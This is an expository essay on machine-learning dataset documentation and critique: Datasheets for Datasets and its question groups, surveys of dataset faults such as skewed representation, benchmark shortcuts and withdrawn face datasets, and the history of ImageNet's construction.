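# Datasheets for Datasets and the Google Ethical AI team's critical work on datasets

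## What a datasheet asks and how its questions were developed

In machine learning, a dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs or film reviews, that developers use to train or test a model. Many datasets also include labels, such as a name for each face or a positive or negative mark for each review. Attaching labels is called annotation, and researchers often give this work to crowdworkers, who earn a small sum per task through an online platform. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which combine a dataset with a scoring rule.

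A model reproduces the patterns in its training examples, so it tends to do badly on cases unlike them. If the benchmark has the same gaps as the training data, nobody sees the problem until the model is in use. Facial analysis supplied a well-known case. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial systems that classify a person's gender from a photograph. For the test they assembled portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labeled them by gender and skin type. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Two existing benchmarks could easily have hidden such a gap, because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one (IJB-A) and 86.2% of the other (Adience). Darker-skinned women were only 4.4% of IJB-A. On a test set with that make-up, a classifier that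 got 34.7% of them wrong would lose about one and a half percentage points of overall accuracy. (The study tested finished products and not their training data, so it cannot tell how much of the gap came from there.)

In 2018, machine learning had no standard way to document datasets, although database researchers had long studied provenance, the record of where data comes from, and fields such as geoscience and medicine had their own conventions for describing data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) reports this gap without really explaining it, though its discussion of the work involved suggests one reason. Documentation takes up the time of dataset creators, who build a dataset, while much of the benefit goes to dataset consumers, who later choose it to train or test a model. The paper proposes the datasheet, a document in which creators answer a set list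 of questions about how they made the dataset, what it contains and how others should use it.

The first draft went online on 23 March 2018. Its lead author, Timnit Gebru, was then at Microsoft Research, as were four of her six coauthors: Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, Hanna Wallach, Hal Daumé III (also at the University of Maryland) and Kate Crawford (also at the AI Now Institute). Jamie Morgenstern was at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Briana Vecchione at Cornell. The January 2020 version lists Gebru at Google, and the final manuscript lists her at the organization Black in AI. The article printed in *Communications of the ACM* in December 2021 lists her at the DAIR Institute, which she founded.

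Datasheets began outside Google, before Gebru moved there later in 2018. She and Margaret Mitchell led its Ethical AI team, which studied the social effects of machine learning. Remi Denton (Emily Denton on the papers of the time) and Alex Hanna were also on the team, and later wrote, with others, a survey of problems with datasets and a history of the image dataset ImageNet. Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021.

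### The analogy with electronic components

The name "datasheet" comes from the electronics industry, where every component, even a cheap capacitor, comes with a sheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. An engineer who buys a capacitor needs to know how far it may stray from its nominal value, and at what temperatures and voltages. The March 2018 draft develops this comparison at length and includes a real capacitor's datasheet.

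The analogy works well as an argument about habits, because an industry can come to expect a document with every part, and buyers can learn to be wary of parts without one. It is less helpful for deciding what the document should contain. A capacitor has a handful of relevant properties, each with a unit and an agreed way to measure it. The relevant properties of a dataset depend on the task, and its creators do not know all the tasks. For example, the share of people over 60 in a set of face photographs matters a great deal for a system that lets pensioners into their accounts, but hardly at all for a photo-sorting toy.

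Gebru and colleagues acknowledge part of this in the draft, where they name liability and hidden failures as places where the comparison weakens. Face recognition provides an example of hidden failure. According to Buolamwini and Gebru, one system had a reported accuracy of 97.35% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, the standard benchmark of the time, but its developers had not broken the figure down by race or gender. An estimated 77.5% of the people in that benchmark were male and 83.5% were White. A test bench would probably reveal a comparably faulty capacitor, but here the benchmark used to test the system was itself skewed.

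### The seven groups of questions

The final version has 50 questions in seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset. Each group also ends with "Any other comments?", which brings the total to 57. The counts below exclude those closing questions.

| Group | Questions | An example | When creators deal with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | "For what purpose was the dataset created?" | No set time |
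| Composition | 15 | "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?" | Read before collecting any data, answer afterwards |
| Collection process | 11 | "Did the individuals in question consent to the collection and use of their data?" | Read before collecting any data, answer afterwards |
| Preprocessing, cleaning, labeling | 3 | "Is the software that was used to preprocess/clean/label the data available?" | Read before this work starts, answer when it is done |
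| Uses | 5 | "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" | No set time |
| Distribution | 6 | "When will the dataset be distributed?" | Before distribution, internal or external |
| Maintenance | 7 | "Is there an erratum?" | Before distribution |

The motivation group is short and partly meant to reveal funding interests. Creators name whoever paid for the dataset, and the grant if there was one. Composition is the longest group. Creators say what each example represents and whether the dataset is a sample of something larger. If it is, they say whether the sample is representative and how they checked. If the dataset consists of links to web pages or posts, they say whether anyone guarantees that those will remain available and whether an archived copy exists.

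Under collection, creators describe the instruments or software they used, who collected the data and how much those people were paid, and whether an ethics board reviewed the project. Eight questions in the composition and collection groups apply only to datasets that relate to people. Gebru and colleagues want that phrase read broadly, so that any text a person wrote counts. The questions cover whether someone could identify individuals from the data, whether it reveals details such as religion or health, and whether people were notified, gave consent and have a way to withdraw it.

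The preprocessing questions help consumers judge whether the creators have discarded information the consumers need. For example, text stored as a "bag of words" keeps the words but not their order, so it can't be used for tasks that depend on order. In the section on uses, creators list what people have done with the dataset, what else it might suit, and anything in its composition that could lead to unfair treatment of a group. The distribution section covers licenses, fees and export controls. The maintenance section covers a contact address, plans for corrections, what happens to old versions, and any promise to the people in the data about how long the creators would keep it.

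The timing in the last column matters because a creator who reads the consent question before scraping a website can still ask permission or pick another source, but afterwards can only answer "No". Gebru and colleagues hope that the questions will lead creators to change the process while it is still under way, and this is the part of the design that could prevent harm as well as disclose it. Nothing enforces the timing, though, and a datasheet filled in just before release looks the same as one that shaped the project from the start.

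### Two years of revision

Gebru and colleagues revised the questions over about two years. They wrote a first list from their own experience of how datasets go wrong, then tried it on two well-known datasets: Labeled Faces in the Wild, and the polarity dataset of Bo Pang and Lillian Lee at Cornell, which contains film reviews labeled positive or negative. Filling in the answers exposed gaps, overlaps and unclear wording, which they fixed. They had picked these two datasets largely because the original creators had documented them unusually well, which was convenient but also made the test easy.

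Next they took the questions to product teams at two large, unnamed US technology companies and helped some of the teams write datasheets. This trial led to the most changes. They reworded questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, so many now end with a request for a description. They added the group of questions on uses. They also deleted a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, because teams tended to avoid those questions when they were grouped together and were more likely to answer them when each appeared at the stage of work it concerned.

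The March 2018 draft had a question about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. On the advice of lawyers who reviewed the work, the authors replaced questions explicitly about compliance with factual ones, so that creators describe what they did without judging whether it was legal. A company's lawyers have reason to prefer this, since a written "no" to a question about compliance is close to an admission of wrongdoing. Dataset consumers still get most of the relevant facts but have to work out what they imply. Dozens of researchers, practitioners and policy makers also sent comments on the public draft.

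This is limited evidence for the design. Gebru and colleagues do not report how many teams took part or how many finished a datasheet, and they describe no comparison with a different form. Their account supports the claim that people in companies found the later questions easier to answer, but they report no test of whether dataset consumers make better choices with a datasheet than without one.

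### A worked example: Labeled Faces in the Wild

Gary Huang, Manu Ramesh, Tamara Berg and Erik Learned-Miller, most of them at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, released Labeled Faces in the Wild in 2007. Its task is pair matching, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Gebru and colleagues wrote a datasheet for it from the published papers and the project's website, and included it in the appendix to earlier versions of "Datasheets for Datasets".

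The factual questions could be answered. The dataset has 13,233 images of 5,749 people, of whom 1,680 appear more than once, and a National Science Foundation award paid for it. The images came from news articles on the web. The standard Viola-Jones face detector located the faces, and an operator discarded false detections and took each person's name from the caption. The creators had published no demographic figures, but researchers at Michigan State University later estimated them using three crowdworkers per image. Besides the shares of men and of White people already mentioned, their estimates were 8.47% for Black people, 8.03% for Asian people and 1.57% for people aged 20 or under.

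Under "Any other comments?" the datasheet links these percentages to how the creators gathered the images. The detector finds few faces in profile and may make systematic errors by race, gender or age, and newspapers may cover some places and kinds of people more than others. A consumer could get the percentages by counting faces, but the likely reasons for them are much harder to recover from the image files, so it is useful that the datasheet records them.

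Gebru and colleagues had weaker answers to the questions about the people in the photographs. They answered "Unknown" on whether there had been an ethical review, whether anyone had notified the people, and whether anyone had analyzed the dataset's impact on them. On consent they answered no, explaining that the images were already public. When asked about withdrawing consent, they wrote that nobody had explicitly told these people their pictures were going into a dataset, which does not fit well with "Unknown" on notification.

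Some of the answers are also thinly reasoned. The question on sensitive data lists racial origin and biometric data among its examples, but the answer addresses confidentiality instead, stating that the dataset contains nothing confidential because it all came from news stories. Under uses, the datasheet reports "minimal risk for harm", again because the data was already public, yet the next answer warns against high-stakes uses such as law enforcement. That warning would be pointless if public photographs carried so little risk. The warning, written more than ten years after the dataset's release, is the better answer.

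The datasheet for the film reviews also answers "Unknown" when asked who collected the data, over what period, and whether anyone reviewed the ethics. These datasets had exemplary documentation, so an outsider documenting an ordinary dataset years later would presumably leave more blanks. The final version of the paper keeps only the film-review example and changes "Unknown" to say that the people who wrote the datasheet did not know. This is more exact, because Pang and Lee might well have known.

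### Related formats

Several other documentation formats date from the same year. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed data statements for language datasets, which record details such as the language variety and the speakers' demographics. Gebru and colleagues suggest adding questions about these details to a datasheet where they apply. Sarah Holland and four coauthors proposed the dataset nutrition label in *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018). It relies much more on computation, using statistical modules to summarize the data and present the results in a standard layout. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, treat the datasheet and the label as complementary, with the datasheet qualitative and the label quantitative.

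A model card is a short account of what a model is for and how well it performs, including for different groups of people. Mitchell and eight coauthors, including Gebru, introduced it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). A datasheet cannot replace a model card because, as *EvalCards* (2025) points out, datasheets give no consolidated account of a model's performance or the conditions under which it was measured. A dataset card is a shorter documentation page attached to a dataset on the sharing platform Hugging Face.

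### Limits, and the case against automation

Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet suits a dataset that does not change. For a dataset that changes occasionally, they recommend a new datasheet with each version. For a constant stream of data, the questions themselves need to change. An earlier version of their paper suggests, for example, giving the number of examples per second instead of a total.

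Creators also cannot foresee every use of a dataset, which is a weakness in the analogy with electronics. Even for a use they foresee, they may be unable to check for bias, because the check often requires demographic labels that they do not have, sometimes because the labels were left out to protect the subjects' privacy. If the data was scraped from websites, there may be no way to ask the subjects for this information. Aggregate figures can sometimes help. For example, the Enron email dataset has no demographic information on individual employees, but demographic figures exist for the company's workforce as a whole.

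Creating a datasheet always takes time, and "Datasheets for Datasets" accepts that organizations would have to change their workflows and incentives to make room for it. The earlier version also warns that a datasheet may expose an organization to legal risk or reveal proprietary information, a concern the final version omits. The final version concludes that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks (the earlier one says "significantly" outweigh), but neither version quantifies them. Fabris and colleagues wrote full datasheets and nutrition labels for the three most popular datasets in algorithmic fairness research, but judged that this would not scale with limited resources, so they covered the more than 200 datasets in their survey with a much shorter format of their own.

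Software could reduce the work of creating a datasheet, but Gebru and colleagues say the process "is not intended to be automated". Their objection is that automation would let creators skip the reflection a datasheet is supposed to prompt, not that software would get the answers wrong. This argument is persuasive for the questions on purpose, consent and unsuitable uses, where most of the value comes from the thinking. It has much less force for counts, file formats and broken links, and later authors have disputed which parts should be automated. For example, the manually written datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild gives 5,749 people in one answer and 5,649 in a table two pages later. The first figure must be right, since the 1,680 people with several photographs and the 4,069 with only one add up to it, and a short script would have caught the error.

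## The survey of dataset problems and the case for smaller, documented datasets

A datasheet covers one dataset, so even a good one doesn't show how common that dataset's faults are or why the field keeps producing them. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) addressed these questions by reviewing other researchers' findings. Amandalynne Paullada and Emily Bender were in the University of Washington's linguistics department, Inioluwa Deborah Raji was at the Mozilla Foundation, and Remi Denton and Alex Hanna were at Google. They presented a first version at a workshop in 2020 and published a longer one in the journal *Patterns* in November 2021.

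The journal version has 151 references and focuses mostly on images and language. Paullada and colleagues sort the literature into work on how creators design datasets, work on methods for finding and repairing faults, and work on "dataset culture", meaning how researchers use, share and reuse data. They don't state a rule for choosing papers, whereas a systematic review would list its search terms and count what it left out. Their survey can therefore show that some prominent datasets have faults and classify those faults, but it can't estimate how many datasets have them, especially since researchers tend to audit datasets they already suspect. The workshop version calls the problems "endemic to ML datasets". The journal version changes this to "endemic to many machine learning datasets", which is about the strongest claim the method can support.

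### Four charges against datasets

Representation can be skewed both in who appears in a dataset and in how annotators describe them. Wang, Narayanan and Russakovsky built REVISE, a tool that compares images with the text attached to them. With it, they found that annotators overwhelmingly labeled outdoor athletes as men, and labeled people as men even when the figures were too small for anyone to tell. More photographs of female athletes might even out the first pattern but would not change the second, which comes from annotators' assumptions.

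Models can also score well without the skill a benchmark is supposed to test. To check for this, researchers remove the part of the input that a person would need, retrain the model and see whether the score drops sharply. Gururangan and colleagues did this in 2018 with natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Models that saw only the second sentence still did well, because certain words, such as negations, appeared much more often under one label than under the others. Similarly, a model can predict pneumonia from chest X-rays by using markings specific to one hospital.

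Paullada and colleagues go further and argue that some tasks should not exist, because no set of examples could contain the answer. One of their cases is GermEval Task 1, a contest in which Johannßen, Biemann and colleagues (2020) asked competitors to reproduce a ranking of college applicants from short texts the applicants had written. The ranking was based on the sum of standardized school grades and IQ scores, according to the University of Hamburg call for entries. Paullada and colleagues object that the contest assumes that such texts reveal IQ and that IQ is worth measuring. The organizers acknowledged on the contest's website, the University of Hamburg's *GermEval 2020 Shared Task*, that the boundary between science and pseudoscience is contested where IQ is involved. They also cited research in which word use predicted academic development better than grades did.

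The winning entry, which Çöltekin describes in *Predicting Educational Achievement Using Linear Models*, used simple linear models and reached a correlation of 0.370 with the ranking. The texts therefore held some information about the label, which weakens the claim that nobody could infer it from them. But this correlation accounts for only about 14% of the variation and could come from spelling, length or schooling, so it is a poor basis for judging any one applicant. It also does not address the objection to IQ itself.

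The main evidence of careless annotation and documentation comes from a rebuilt test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the procedure used to build ImageNet, the image benchmark, as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave crowdworkers the same kind of task. Existing models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the 10,000 new images, with the best model falling from 83% to 72%.

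Model accuracy depended heavily on "selection frequency", the share of workers who pick an image as an example of its class. Recht and colleagues drew three test sets from one pool of candidate images. Accuracy was 11.8 percentage points lower than on the original test set for the set with the lowest average selection frequency, and 2.1 points higher for the set with the highest.

Paullada and colleagues infer from this that "ground truth" labels do not correspond to truth, and they blame poor documentation, but neither inference fits very well. Recht and colleagues had removed mislabeled images by hand from all three sets, so the sets differed in how easy the pictures were, not in whether the labels were right. They had also picked ImageNet partly because its creators documented it carefully. Good documentation still left room for a choice that changed accuracy by 14 points, which is perhaps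 a more worrying result for anyone who relies on datasheets.

Most of the drop later turned out to be a statistical side effect of the rebuilding. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the new images to the old ones by selection frequency, which they measured with about ten workers per image. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compares this to flipping each coin in a pile ten times and keeping those that always land heads, which lets some fair coins through by luck. The candidate photographs were probably harder on average than ImageNet's, so their high scores were more likely to be due to luck.

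In Engstrom and colleagues' simplest model, *n* workers rate each image, and the numbers α and β describe how selection frequencies vary in the candidate pool. A share (α + β)/(*n* + α + β) of the rebuilt set still follows the harder pool. With ten workers and α and β both equal to 2, that share is 4/14, or 29%. Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers rate each image again and found average selection frequencies of 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new. After correcting for the bias, they could not account for about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy. Paullada and colleagues do not cite this work, although it appeared 18 months before the journal version of their survey. They had no search rule, so they could easily have missed it.

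### Charges against dataset culture

Researchers compete for the top score on a benchmark, and the score usually leaves out energy use, model size and how errors fall on different groups. Paullada and colleagues argue that this competition crowds out other kinds of evaluation. Years of competition on ImageNet do not seem to have produced models that fit only its test set, which is a related worry. Recht and colleagues found that the ranking of models hardly changed on new images, and that each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If researchers had merely been fitting the old test, later models would have gained less on the new images than on the old test.

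A different kind of complaint concerns data reused out of context. The US National Institutes of Health collected health data from the Akimel O'odham, whom outsiders called the Pima, at the Gila River Indian Community in Arizona. Diabetes was common there, for reasons that go back to displacement by settlers. The data ended up in a public repository, and programmers have used it thousands of times as a practice exercise. The historian Joanna Radin traced this history and noted that people were refining algorithms that "had nothing to do with diabetes", while taking part in research had not significantly reduced diabetes or obesity in the community. Such reuse is objectionable even if nobody leaked data or broke a license, and accurate documentation would not have prevented it.

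DukeMTMC's creators tried to take their data back. In 2014, researchers filmed about 2,000 students walking between classes at Duke University, using eight cameras, and released over 14 hours of video for research on tracking people (figures from *Duke MTMC*, a profile of the dataset). Filming outdoors and sharing the data without protections departed from the university's ethics guidelines. After press reports and an investigation by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace, the creators took the dataset down in 2019. One of them apologized in *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019), published in the student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle. By then researchers in several countries had downloaded the dataset, and Chinese researchers accounted for 47.8% of the citations that Harvey and LaPlace had verified.

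Researchers kept using the data after it was withdrawn. An early count by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, found at least 135 later papers that used it, at least 116 of them through derived datasets. For *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), the same three researchers read 946 papers that cited DukeMTMC, Labeled Faces in the Wild or MS-Celeb-1M, a set of celebrity faces that Microsoft had withdrawn. In a 20% sample, they counted 73 uses of DukeMTMC or its derivatives in papers from 2020, or about 365 for the full year if scaled up. They treat their counts as lower bounds because they kept finding derivatives missing from their list.

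Derived versions were easy to make. The most popular one consists of images of people cropped from the video frames, apparently by an automatic process. The old web address returned only an error, so a newcomer could easily miss that the creators had withdrawn the data. MS-Celeb-1M and its derivatives had 54 uses in the equivalent sample. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects still using it in December 2022. The search methods differed, so this is weak evidence of a decline.

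Some people who audit datasets also criticize withdrawing them. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of the image collection LAION-400M, says that closing a dataset after an audit is often "a step backwards" because it does little about the underlying problems. Withdrawal can also prevent outsiders from studying data that shaped systems still in use.

### The argument for smaller datasets

Paullada and colleagues draw a conclusion about the whole field from these cases. Their argument runs roughly like this:

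1. Researchers earn recognition for high scores and fast progress, and little for careful work on data.
2. Repairing datasets one at a time leaves those incentives intact, so new faults keep appearing.
3. Much apparent progress on benchmarks rests on accidental cues, so giving up some scale would cost less real ability than the scores suggest. (They leave the second half of this mostly implicit.)
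4. People whose pictures, words and labor go into a dataset have claims to consent, privacy and fair treatment, however useful the models are.
5. Data that meets these standards costs more to make, so the field should accept higher costs and smaller datasets.

The last step of the argument appears in full only in the workshop version, which predicts that careful datasets will be smaller than the most celebrated benchmarks and that this will encourage methods that go beyond "idolizing scale". The *Patterns* version still mentions the higher cost, but omits the word "smaller" and the prediction about methods.

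The survey's best example of a failed attempt to fix a dataset is VQA-CP, a rearranged version of a dataset of questions about images. Its creators meant it to stop models from exploiting patterns in the answers, but other researchers found that randomly generated answers did well on it.

*Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2019) uses archives as a model for careful data collection, contrasting their "interventionist" approach with the "laissez-faire" collection common in machine learning. An archive starts with a mission statement about whose records it wants, whereas machine learning researchers often start with whatever is available. Judging by titles, at least 21 papers at one 2019 language conference used Twitter, other social media or online news. Archives also employ full-time curators, record what they accept and reject, enforce codes of ethics and share costs through consortia.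 A datasheet would be only one part of such a system, roughly equivalent to the archive's appraisal record. Jo and Gebru do not treat curation as neutral, since archives mostly preserved the papers of governments and elites until the 1960s.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) applies the argument to the web text used to train language models. It argues that size does not guarantee diversity, because each step of collection favors some people over others. OpenAI built the training data for GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of US Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can reduce diversity further. The creators of one large corpus discarded any page containing a word from a list of about 400, most of them related to sex, and so probably lost many pages by and for LGBTQ people.

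A developer who keeps adding text without documenting it ends up with a dataset too large to document afterwards, a problem Bender and colleagues call documentation debt. They recommend budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting only as much data as that budget covers.

How much this rule limits dataset size depends on what counts as thorough documentation. If someone has to read all the data, the rule forbids modern language models, since reading the 570GB behind GPT-3 would take one person roughly 700 years at 250 words a minute without a break. But a developer could still list the sources, licenses and filters for a dataset of that size, and many datasheet questions are about facts of this kind. If such a list is enough, the rule mainly requires developers to disclose this information.

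### How the premises have fared

The premise about accidental cues has held up worst. Bender and colleagues wrote that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models do well on tests of understanding, and suggested that the field might have been "led down the garden path". In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A cue such as a stray negation can't produce this proof, because there was no known proof to copy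 and Lean rejects any wrong step, however plausible. One can still dispute whether the model "understands" anything, but the forecast that scale would lead research astray looks wrong.

The evidence does not show that the volume of data alone produced the results. Selection, size and documentation are separate matters, though the 2020 and 2021 papers tend to treat them as one. The developers of GPT-3 already selected their data, using a classifier to pick web pages that resembled those linked from Reddit. Paullada and colleagues cite work by Le Bras and colleagues in which models trained on filtered data coped better with unfamiliar examples. Such results support selection, but a company can carefully filter a vast crawl, keep most of it and publish nothing about the process. Bender and colleagues criticized the GPT-3 filter because nobody had measured what else it removed.

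The criticism of benchmarks has held up much better. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The bad tests are an annotation fault of the kind Paullada and colleagues describe. The leaked problems are partly a documentation fault, because it is hard to rule out leaks without a record of the training data. OpenAI had released the benchmark in 2024 as a screened subset of an earlier one, to fix problems in the original. Its failure supports the premise that fixing datasets one by one does not stop problems from recurring, though one case can't show that incentives are the cause.

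Questions of consent, privacy and ownership, such as whether the students at Duke agreed to appear in a dataset, don't depend on what models can do. They are also separate from each other. A photographer's open license may settle the copyright in a picture even if the person in it knows nothing about its use. As of 2021, Illinois was the only US state that required companies to notify people and get their written consent before using their biometric data. Another complaint, which licenses don't address, is that crowdworkers' pay is low and unstable.

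Protecting privacy and copyright can also conflict with fair representation. Jo and Gebru note that a melanoma detector needs images of many skin types, and that collecting them means gathering sensitive information from more people. The legal scholar Amanda Levendowski argues that US fair use should let developers train on copyrighted work because the freely available alternatives are often older and more biased.

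The capability evidence does change how much developers would lose by acting on the ethical claims. They would have lost little by giving up large scraped datasets if the resulting progress had been mostly illusory. But models trained on such data can now help to prove famous theorems, so a rule that limits collection to what people have agreed to may mean giving up a great deal, and its defenders have to argue that consent is worth that loss.

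## Histories of datasets, with ImageNet as the main case

Even when a datasheet records that nobody asked the people in a photograph for consent, it can't explain why the dataset's creators thought they didn't need to ask. In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) proposed studying such questions historically. The short workshop paper, dated July 2020, sets out a research program on how benchmark datasets came about and whose judgments went into them, but reports no findings of its own. In 2021 Denton and Hanna published three studies, with different coauthors, that carry out parts of this program.

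### Datasets as infrastructure

Denton and colleagues treat datasets as infrastructure, a term this literature uses for background that other work depends on and that its users stop noticing. A classifier learns only the categories that a dataset's creators chose, and researchers come to equate a higher score on a well-known benchmark with progress. Denton and colleagues also compare popular datasets to the fruit fly, which biologists study largely because it is cheap, available and easy to handle. In both fields, researchers may mistake a peculiarity of the fly or the dataset for something that is true more generally.

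Denton and colleagues use the term "naturalization" for what happens when users forget the choices that went into a dataset and treat it as neutral. As evidence, they point out that machine learning textbooks contain little or nothing about data, and that papers announcing new datasets leave out many of the decisions behind them. The idea is plausible but hard to refute. Several teams had already audited ImageNet by 2020, which seems to contradict it, but the theory also allows for people noticing infrastructure again when it breaks down.

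The paper recommends undoing naturalization through genealogy, a method from the philosopher Michel Foucault for tracing how a practice came about and under what conditions and relations of power. The program has four questions, each with its own method.

| Question | Planned method |
|---|---|
| How do dataset creators describe and justify their decisions? | Content analysis of papers and documentation |
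| How did particular benchmark datasets come about? | Close histories of a few datasets, with interviews of creators and others who worked on them |
| How do benchmark datasets gain authority, and how does this affect research? | Analysis of citations and institutional networks |
| How do people collect and annotate data now? | Fieldwork in centers such as Silicon Valley, Toronto and Montreal |

The 2021 studies take up the first three questions. None of them includes the fieldwork.

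### How Li's team built ImageNet

*On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* (2021) is a critical history of ImageNet. Denton, Hanna and Razvan Amironesei contributed equally to it, and Andrew Smart and Hilary Nicole were coauthors. Its story begins with Fei-Fei Li, then a junior professor at Princeton, whose senior colleagues thought the project too ambitious and whose applications for federal money failed. The linguist Christiane Fellbaum had told Li about an abandoned plan to find one picture for every concept in WordNet, and Li wanted to find many for each. WordNet, a database begun at Princeton in the 1980s, groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, in which a greyhound is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal.

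Li and two other members of the original team, Jia Deng and Olga Russakovsky, described the steps again in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019). The team took its list of concepts from WordNet and entered each one into several image search engines, adding related terms and translations. Only about 10% of the results showed the right thing, so people had to check them. Deng worked out that Princeton undergraduates would need 19 years to do this. The team also considered having software do part of the sorting, but then the labels would have been no better than the software.

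ImageNet's creators turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform. A worker saw one concept, such as "Burmese cat", with its definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate images, and clicked on every image that showed it. About 49,000 people in 167 countries did this work, and a majority vote settled disagreements. The finished dataset had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. PASCAL VOC, its main predecessor, had 19,737 images in 20 categories.

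Most researchers know ImageNet through a competition held yearly from 2010 to 2017, which used about 1.4 million of the dataset's images, sorted into 1,000 categories. In 2011 the leading entries failed to include the right label among their five best guesses for about 25% of images. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues at the University of Toronto cut this to 16% with a neural network that had 60 million adjustable parameters. Many people date the rise of deep learning from this result.

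### Archaeology and genealogy

The history of ImageNet builds on *Excavating AI*, a 2019 essay by Crawford and Paglen. The essay offers an "archeology of datasets" that examines the assumptions in ImageNet's hierarchy, its categories and its individual labeled pictures. The hierarchy had more than 2,800 categories of people, including "Failure", "Hypocrite" and many slurs. A child in sunglasses was labeled "failure, loser", and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane was labeled a "snob". Crawford and Paglen also built ImageNet Roulette, an app that labeled users' photographs with a model they had trained only on the categories of people.

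The app showed how a model behaves when it is trained on the labels, but it could not show that ordinary ImageNet models behaved the same way. Those models were trained on the competition's 1,000 categories, only three of which were kinds of people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players.

Hanna and colleagues argue that a genealogy should do more than expose hidden assumptions, because exposure alone suggests that bias can be removed once it is seen. It should also explain what made the dataset possible, such as cheap crowdwork and the demands of funders and publishers, and how these conditions determined the roles of creators and annotators. Unlike Foucault, they want their history to lead to better technical standards, and they endorse datasheets.

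In practice the two methods are closer than this suggests. Hanna and colleagues used discourse analysis, which means reading texts for their unstated assumptions. They list 15 sources: ten by or about ImageNet's creators, including papers, slides, recorded talks and a news article, and five by other researchers. They report no interviews, although the 2020 program had called for them. They also include nothing by annotators, mostly because few such texts exist. These sources are good evidence of how the creators justified their work in public, but much weaker evidence of what happened between the people involved. They also can't show how any assumption affected a model, because that requires testing models. Yang and colleagues cite some tests of this kind, including studies in which models trained on the competition images did worse on pictures from outside Europe and the United States.

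The paper praises the creators for being unusually open about their methods. Its approach depends on that openness, because a discourse analyst would have very little to criticize if a company published nothing about its data.

### "The unreasonable effectiveness of data"

Hanna and colleagues say that ImageNet helped make the accumulation of data "an end in itself". In the early 2000s Li worked on learning from a handful of examples because, Li later recalled, digital pictures were scarce. After 2012 the tone changed. Two of the sources have "unreasonable effectiveness of data", or nearly that, in their titles, and one of them describes an internal Google collection of 300 million images. Other fields built their own versions of ImageNet, such as ShapeNet for three-dimensional models and MusicNet for classical recordings, and a 2018 blog post announced that language processing's "ImageNet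 moment" had arrived.

This shows that a preference for more data became customary, but "an end in itself" is too strong. Hanna and colleagues define the ideology as a belief that more data makes instruments more accurate, which treats data as a means. The researchers they quote had evidence for that belief, since the Google team got record accuracy from its 300 million images, so the belief could be correct even if it was widely unexamined.

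The argument also concerns fairness. If every failure is due to missing examples, the remedy is always to collect more, and only the companies with the most data can provide it. Hanna and colleagues illustrate this with a Twitter dispute from June 2020, after a vision model had turned pictures of Barack Obama and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez into White-looking faces. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, attributed this to the data. Gebru replied that critics of computer vision had raised much broader objections to the technology and its uses.

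Hanna and colleagues call LeCun's explanation restrictive and purely technical. But it explained one model's output, and anyone could test it by retraining that model on a different mix of faces. Gebru's work with Buolamwini had also treated the make-up of benchmarks as important. LeCun could be right about why the faces came out White, and Gebru could be right that better data would not settle whether, for example, the police should use such systems. The worry about large companies applies more to training than to testing. The portraits in *Gender Shades* were enough for two researchers to expose flaws in commercial products, but far too few to train a competitive face model.

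### Meaning at a glance

Hanna and colleagues also argue that ImageNet's creators treated the meaning of a picture as something anyone can see at once. When the creators called search results 10% accurate and asked workers to "verify" labels, they implied that each picture has a correct label that workers could confirm. The instructions contained no rules for interpretation and encouraged speed. According to Crawford and Paglen, workers sorted an average of 50 images a minute. In a 2012 talk, Li described an experiment in which people who saw a picture for a fraction of a second could still say what was in it, and said the student who wrote one of the descriptions was "not special".

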